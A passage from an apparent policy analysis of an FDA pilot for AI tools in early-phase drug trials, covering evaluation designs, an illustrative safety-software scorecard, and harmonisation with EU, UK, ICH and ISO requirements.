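Comparing against concurrent trials avoids some of these problems but doesn't remove the differences between companies. IQVIA (2026) compared AI-enabled programs at emerging drug companies with programs without AI at companies of the same segment and size. It found a 75% Phase 1 success rate for the AI-enabled programs over the latest three-year window and called the benefit "tantalizing". Matching companies by segment and size is a sensible start, but those that used AI may also have chosen better-understood diseases or had more money. "Success" in such figures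 usually means that the drug moved to the next phase, which depends partly on how eager the sponsor is to continue.

A stepped rollout is usually the best choice for routine tasks. Suppose four hospitals start using safety software in random order, three months apart. At the first hospital, review time falls from five days to three. At those still waiting, it falls from five to four over the same period, so the software probably saved about one day rather than two. In dose-escalation trials, later periods have both more AI use and higher doses, so a rise in severe reactions could come from the drug. The FDA should therefore compare hospitals treating patients at the same dose. A trial may also end before every hospital starts using the software, in which case a CRO could stagger its introduction across several trials instead.

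Simulation is useful for asking what would have happened at a dose nobody received, but only as a supplement to evidence from patients.

Lindus suggested another comparison, in which the software runs alongside the trial without influencing decisions, and researchers later compare its saved output with the final results. This safely tests whether early predictions were right, but it can't show whether people would have acted on them. For safety software, an independent doctor should still see urgent alerts, since it would be hard to justify withholding a correct warning while a participant was in danger.

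### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below is for software that flags possible severe reactions in ten cancer trials. The trials have 240 participants in total, each followed for ten weeks, with 48 severe reactions expected. A physician still reads every report. The thresholds are illustrative, and the FDA and the sponsors would agree on the real ones before the first participant joined.

| Measure | Target | Pause and investigate if |
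|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to physician review (previously 5 days) | Median of 3 days or less, and at least 1 day faster than at waiting sites | The median exceeds 5 days at any site |
| Severe reactions flagged | At least 44 of the first 48 | The software misses five, or any miss affects a dose decision |
| Alert burden | No more than 7 alerts per 100 participant-weeks | There are more than 10 |
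| True alerts | At least 25% | Fewer than 15% are true |
| Time spent reviewing alerts | No more than 30 minutes per participant | It exceeds 1 hour |
| Dose decisions | A complete five-part record for every one | Any record is missing |
| Fairness | Results for each type of site and each chosen subgroup, with no claim of equal performance | The software misses two reactions in the same group |
| Active use in the final month | At least 75% of trained staff at each type of site | Fewer than 50% use it at any type of site |

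The target for severe reactions is deliberately strict. Software with a true detection rate of 80% would have only about a 2% chance of passing. That chance rises to 47% at a true rate of 90% and almost 99% at 97%. The FDA would therefore reject some fairly good tools to avoid approving a dangerous one. Faster reviews or high staff ratings should not make up for failing this test. If the trials produce fewer than 48 severe reactions, the agency should collect more data or call the result inconclusive, without changing the target.

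## Aligning the pilot with other regulators

Many early-phase trials run in several countries, so a sponsor that has satisfied the FDA about an AI tool may have to start again with another regulator. BIO urged the FDA to consider global regulatory alignment, Al-Faruque reported, though the article does not name specific regulators or rules. ACRO, whose members work in more than 90 countries, was more specific. Besides the NIST framework and the FDA's draft guidance, it listed two standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on technical requirements.

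ACRO credited the FDA with recognizing all of these in its notice, but the notice cites only the NIST framework and the FDA's own draft. None of the 38 questions mentions another country's regulator, although the deputy commissioner responsible for international affairs signed the notice.

### One trial under two sets of rules

The sponsor of the cancer trial uses a language model to rank side-effect reports. If two of the trial's four hospitals were in Spain instead, the drug, protocol and software would stay the same, but the sponsor would have two versions of most tasks.

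| Task | United States | Spain, under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | An IND, which the FDA has 30 days to review | An application through the EU's trial portal; a decision from Spain's medicines agency in about 60 days, or up to 106 if there are questions |
| Ethics review | An institutional review board | A Spanish ethics committee |
| Consent | US consent rules and a HIPAA authorization | EU trial rules and data protection notices, in Spanish |
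| Health data | HIPAA | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Urgent safety reports | To the FDA within 7 or 15 days | To the EU's safety database within 7 or 15 days |
| Evidence about the AI tool | A credibility assessment under the draft guidance | No detailed guidance for trials yet |
| General rules on AI | The voluntary NIST framework | The EU AI Act, unless its research exemption applies |

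The deadlines for urgent safety reports match because both sides adopted an ICH guideline on the subject in the 1990s, but no similar guideline exists for AI.

The data rules could cause the most practical trouble. If the software vendor's servers are in the United States, the Spanish reports have to be sent there. The reports carry a code instead of a name, but the hospital can link the code to the patient, so the GDPR usually still applies. The sponsor would need a legal basis for the transfer, such as standard contract terms, and probably a formal assessment of the privacy risks. It could avoid the transfer by running a second copy of the model in Europe, but it would then have to update both copies on the same day, or the safety physician would get two lists ranked by different versions.

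If this trial also sent real-time signals to the FDA, the agency might hear about a severe reaction in Madrid the next day, while the Spanish regulator, which authorized the trial there, might wait up to 15 days for the ordinary report. The simplest solution is for the sponsor to send both regulators the same signal at the same time, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a signal.

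### How far alignment can go

"Alignment" can mean anything from agreeing on general aims to accepting another regulator's conclusions. To estimate roughly how much time each degree of alignment would save, we can assume that the sponsor needs 300 hours to test the ranking model, 100 to write up the results and 50 to answer a regulator's questions.

| Degree of alignment | What the regulators share | Hours for two regulators | Existing example |
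|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 900 | |
| Shared principles | General aims | Up to 900 | The joint US–EU principles on AI |
| Common documentation | The format of the report | 800 | The common format for drug approval applications |
| Harmonized guideline | The tests and standards as well | 500 | The 7- and 15-day safety deadlines |
| Acceptance of another's assessment | The conclusion | 450 | The US–EU agreement on factory inspections |

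If the regulators agree on the tests, the sponsor runs them only once, which accounts for most of the time saved. Accepting the other regulator's assessment saves only another 50 hours here, and it is much harder to negotiate because Spain's regulator would have to trust the FDA's judgment about software that could affect patients in Spain.

Without such acceptance, even a tool that both regulators end up qualifying goes through two reviews. AIM-NASH is AI software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it for that use in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December.

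### The joint principles and the pilot

The EMA and the FDA agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development on 14 January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026). The FDA's notice about the pilot, published 15 weeks later, doesn't mention the principles. The table compares them, as they appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), with the FDA's stated basis for the pilot.

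| Joint principle | Basis of the pilot | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric design | The notice calls for AI that is safe, fair and privacy-protective | Partial |
| 2. Risk-based approach | The draft guidance ties the evidence to the model's risk | Close |
| 3. Adherence to standards, including good practice rules | The FDA promises to maintain its own standards but names no ICH or ISO document | Partial |
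| 4. Clear context of use | The second step of the credibility assessment | Close |
| 5. Multidisciplinary expertise | The notice asks who should take part but sets no requirement | Partial |
| 6. Data governance and documentation | The draft covers the data behind a model; the notice asks how to judge privacy | Partial |
| 7. Good model design and development | The draft asks how the developer built and trained the model | Close |
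| 8. Risk-based performance assessment | The draft also calls for testing people and the model together | Close |
| 9. Life cycle management | The draft's advice mostly concerns manufacturing | Partial |
| 10. Clear, essential information | The notice asks how to measure explainability but does not require plain-language information for patients | Weak |

The two sets of expectations agree most on how to test a model and least on what to tell patients and users. The FDA could remove much of the difference by citing the principles in its selection criteria. This would require little negotiation because the agency helped write the principles.

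That would still be very loose alignment. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the principles are not legally binding, though the law firm expects them to increasingly inform what both agencies want from companies. The principles also contain no numbers, so one regulator could ask for 59 severe reactions detected in a row and another could accept 20, with both following the eighth principle.

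Agreement with the EMA also has a limit for early-phase trials, because national regulators, not the EMA, authorize them. These regulators work together when a trial covers several EU countries. The EMA mostly assesses drugs later, when companies apply to sell them.

### European guidance still to come

European regulators plan to complete more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027, after consulting the public on a concept paper. At a meeting with industry on 2 June, Gabriel Westman of Sweden's medicines agency said the guidance was still being scoped and drafted, according to the summary notes from EMA (2026). Participants discussed whether it should cover applications to start trials as well as applications to sell drugs. The notes also mention a coordination group whose mandate is expected to include both types of application, which would help with the division between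 national regulators and the EMA.

The regulators met industry again on 5 October. ICT&health's *Europe seeks common ground on AI in drug regulation* describes these meetings as discussions that introduce no new binding requirements.

For now, sponsors have the EMA's 2024 reflection paper, which sorts AI uses by "patient risk" and "regulatory impact". The FDA's draft uses "model influence" and "decision consequence", which don't correspond exactly to the EMA's categories. The FDA might rate the ranking model as medium risk because a physician reads every report. A European assessor might decide that the model has little regulatory impact, since it produces no evidence about whether the drug works, but still poses a risk to patients. The sponsor would then have to explain the physician's review differently to each regulator.

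The EMA and the FDA are writing a joint glossary of AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026. The glossary should help sponsors translate between the two systems, although the regulators could still rate the same tool differently even if they share a definition of "risk".

A sponsor with a specific trial may get help sooner from European regulators. They have been testing an advice service for companies preparing trial applications, and it will continue from January 2027, according to EMA's *Clinical trial applications advice pilot becomes permanent* (2026). A company could use the service to ask how much its application should include about its AI tool.

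### The EU AI Act and research

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies to AI in general. Its first provisions took effect in 2025, including bans on certain uses and a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with (EMA, *2025 AI Observatory report*, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) that most uses of AI in developing and supplying medicines will not be subject to these duties.

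The act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A ranking model that a sponsor builds only for its own trials would probably qualify. A commercial product that hospitals also use in ordinary care probably wouldn't, because research is not its sole purpose. It could still fall outside the high-risk category, though.

Dosing software is more likely to face the full requirements. Regulators may consider it a medical device if it is meant to guide individual patients' treatment, and AI in many medical devices counts as high-risk. The sponsor might then need to follow device rules as well as drug trial rules. It should find out which rules apply before choosing Spanish hospitals, since following both sets could add months.

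Experts at a conference in Barcelona in November called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The FDA therefore has to align the pilot with a European system that may change and that the people using it find complicated.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has its own trial approvals and data protection law, so adding a hospital in London would give the sponsor a third set of rules. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), hosts a national commission on AI in healthcare. According to MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the first meeting, in October 2025, the commission was to publish recommendations by summer 2026. The commission focuses mainly on AI and software as medical devices, so its work is more relevant to a dosing tool than to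 software that sorts a sponsor's safety reports.

### What the ICH guidelines and ISO standards would add

The ICH guidelines are the best existing basis for alignment because US, EU and UK regulators have all adopted them. ACRO named E6(R3), the current guideline on good clinical practice, and E9(R1), which covers statistics.

Under E6(R3), sponsors have to check that their computer systems are fit for purpose, keep records of changes to data, and oversee the companies they hire. The effort should be proportionate to the risks posed to participants and to the reliability of the results. All of this applies to the ranking model, so a single set of validation records and change logs could serve both FDA and Spanish inspectors. But E6(R3) gives no test for whether an AI model is accurate enough, so a sponsor could keep thorough records and still be using an inaccurate model.

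E9(R1) introduced the estimand, a precise definition of the treatment effect that a trial aims to measure. The definition specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping the drug. These choices can change a decision, including in a trial that uses AI.

Suppose 20 patients take a cancer drug and eight respond. Four of the others stop because of side effects before their first scan. If the protocol counts those four as failures, the response rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Software that calculates a running response rate might skip patients with no scan and report 8 out of 16, or 50%. A sponsor that planned to continue at 45% or higher would go ahead based on the software's figure but not the protocol's. Two regulators could also receive different figures from the same trial. ACRO asked that comparisons use matching estimands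 wherever AI may change who joins a trial or how researchers measure the outcome.

Another ICH guideline, M15, may be the most useful for dosing tools. It covers mathematical models that inform drug development, and it uses terms such as "context of use" and "model influence" in much the same way as the FDA's draft. Participants at the EMA's June meeting stressed that the European guidance should align with both documents. Regulators therefore already share more terminology for assessing a dosing model than for assessing a ranking model.

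ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. Outside auditors can certify a company against either standard, and the company can show the certificate to any regulator, which would suit a vendor with clients in many countries. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has a process for handling errors, but not that its software catches severe reactions. The FDA could accept the certificate as evidence about security and management and still ask for test results.

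### The case against waiting

BIO asked the FDA to consider alignment with other regulators while the project moves forward, not to wait for it. Waiting would be a mistake. The latest revision of the good clinical practice guideline took about five years from approved concept to final text. At that pace, an ICH guideline on AI in trials begun in 2027 would be ready in 2032, long after vendors had replaced the software that sponsors use now.

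Regulators also don't yet know which rules are worth sharing. The FDA might ask sponsors to test safety software on past cases, while a European regulator might prefer running it alongside normal monitoring. If both tests are used, researchers can compare how well each predicts the software's mistakes in later trials. Regulators may never learn whether the second test is better if they agree from the start to require only the first.

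A weak rule is also harder to change once many countries have adopted it. The FDA could correct a threshold in its own pilot within weeks, but changing an ICH guideline requires agreement among its members. Even a single jurisdiction can take a long time to finalize rules. The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing drew about 1,300 comments and were still under revision when regulators met industry in February, according to EMA (2026).

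If the FDA goes first, however, companies may build their systems around its choices and then resist changing them, and a small sponsor may have to redo its work when the European guidance arrives. At the June meeting, industry representatives called for early convergence on principles, terminology, risk assessment and validation. The FDA could reasonably agree to the first two now, because the principles exist and the glossary is under way. It should take longer to set common validation rules, since the pilot is supposed to help regulators learn what good validation looks like.

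The FDA already has forums for sharing what it learns. White & Case's *New bilateral AI collaboration between the EMA and FDA* mentions the two agencies' long-standing "clusters", where their staff discuss particular topics, and a wider coalition of medicines regulators that both belong to. With participants' permission, the FDA could invite European and UK officials to observe the pilot's checkpoints and see the failures as well as the published results.

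The United States may move further from Europe on how trials begin. The FDA's 2027 budget request proposes a notification pathway as an alternative to the IND, and ACRO supports the proposal. Australia already has such a system, in which sponsors of most trials notify the regulator after an ethics committee approves the study. Depending on how Congress writes the law, FDA reviewers might no longer examine a sponsor's AI plan before the first patient receives the drug, while Spain's regulator still would.

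The FDA could learn much about these differences by including in the pilot at least one trial with European hospitals. The sponsor would write one credibility report, add a page linking it to the ten joint principles, and send it to both regulators. The sponsor would also record every question only one regulator asked and every test it had to repeat. The regulators could use that list to decide what to harmonize first.
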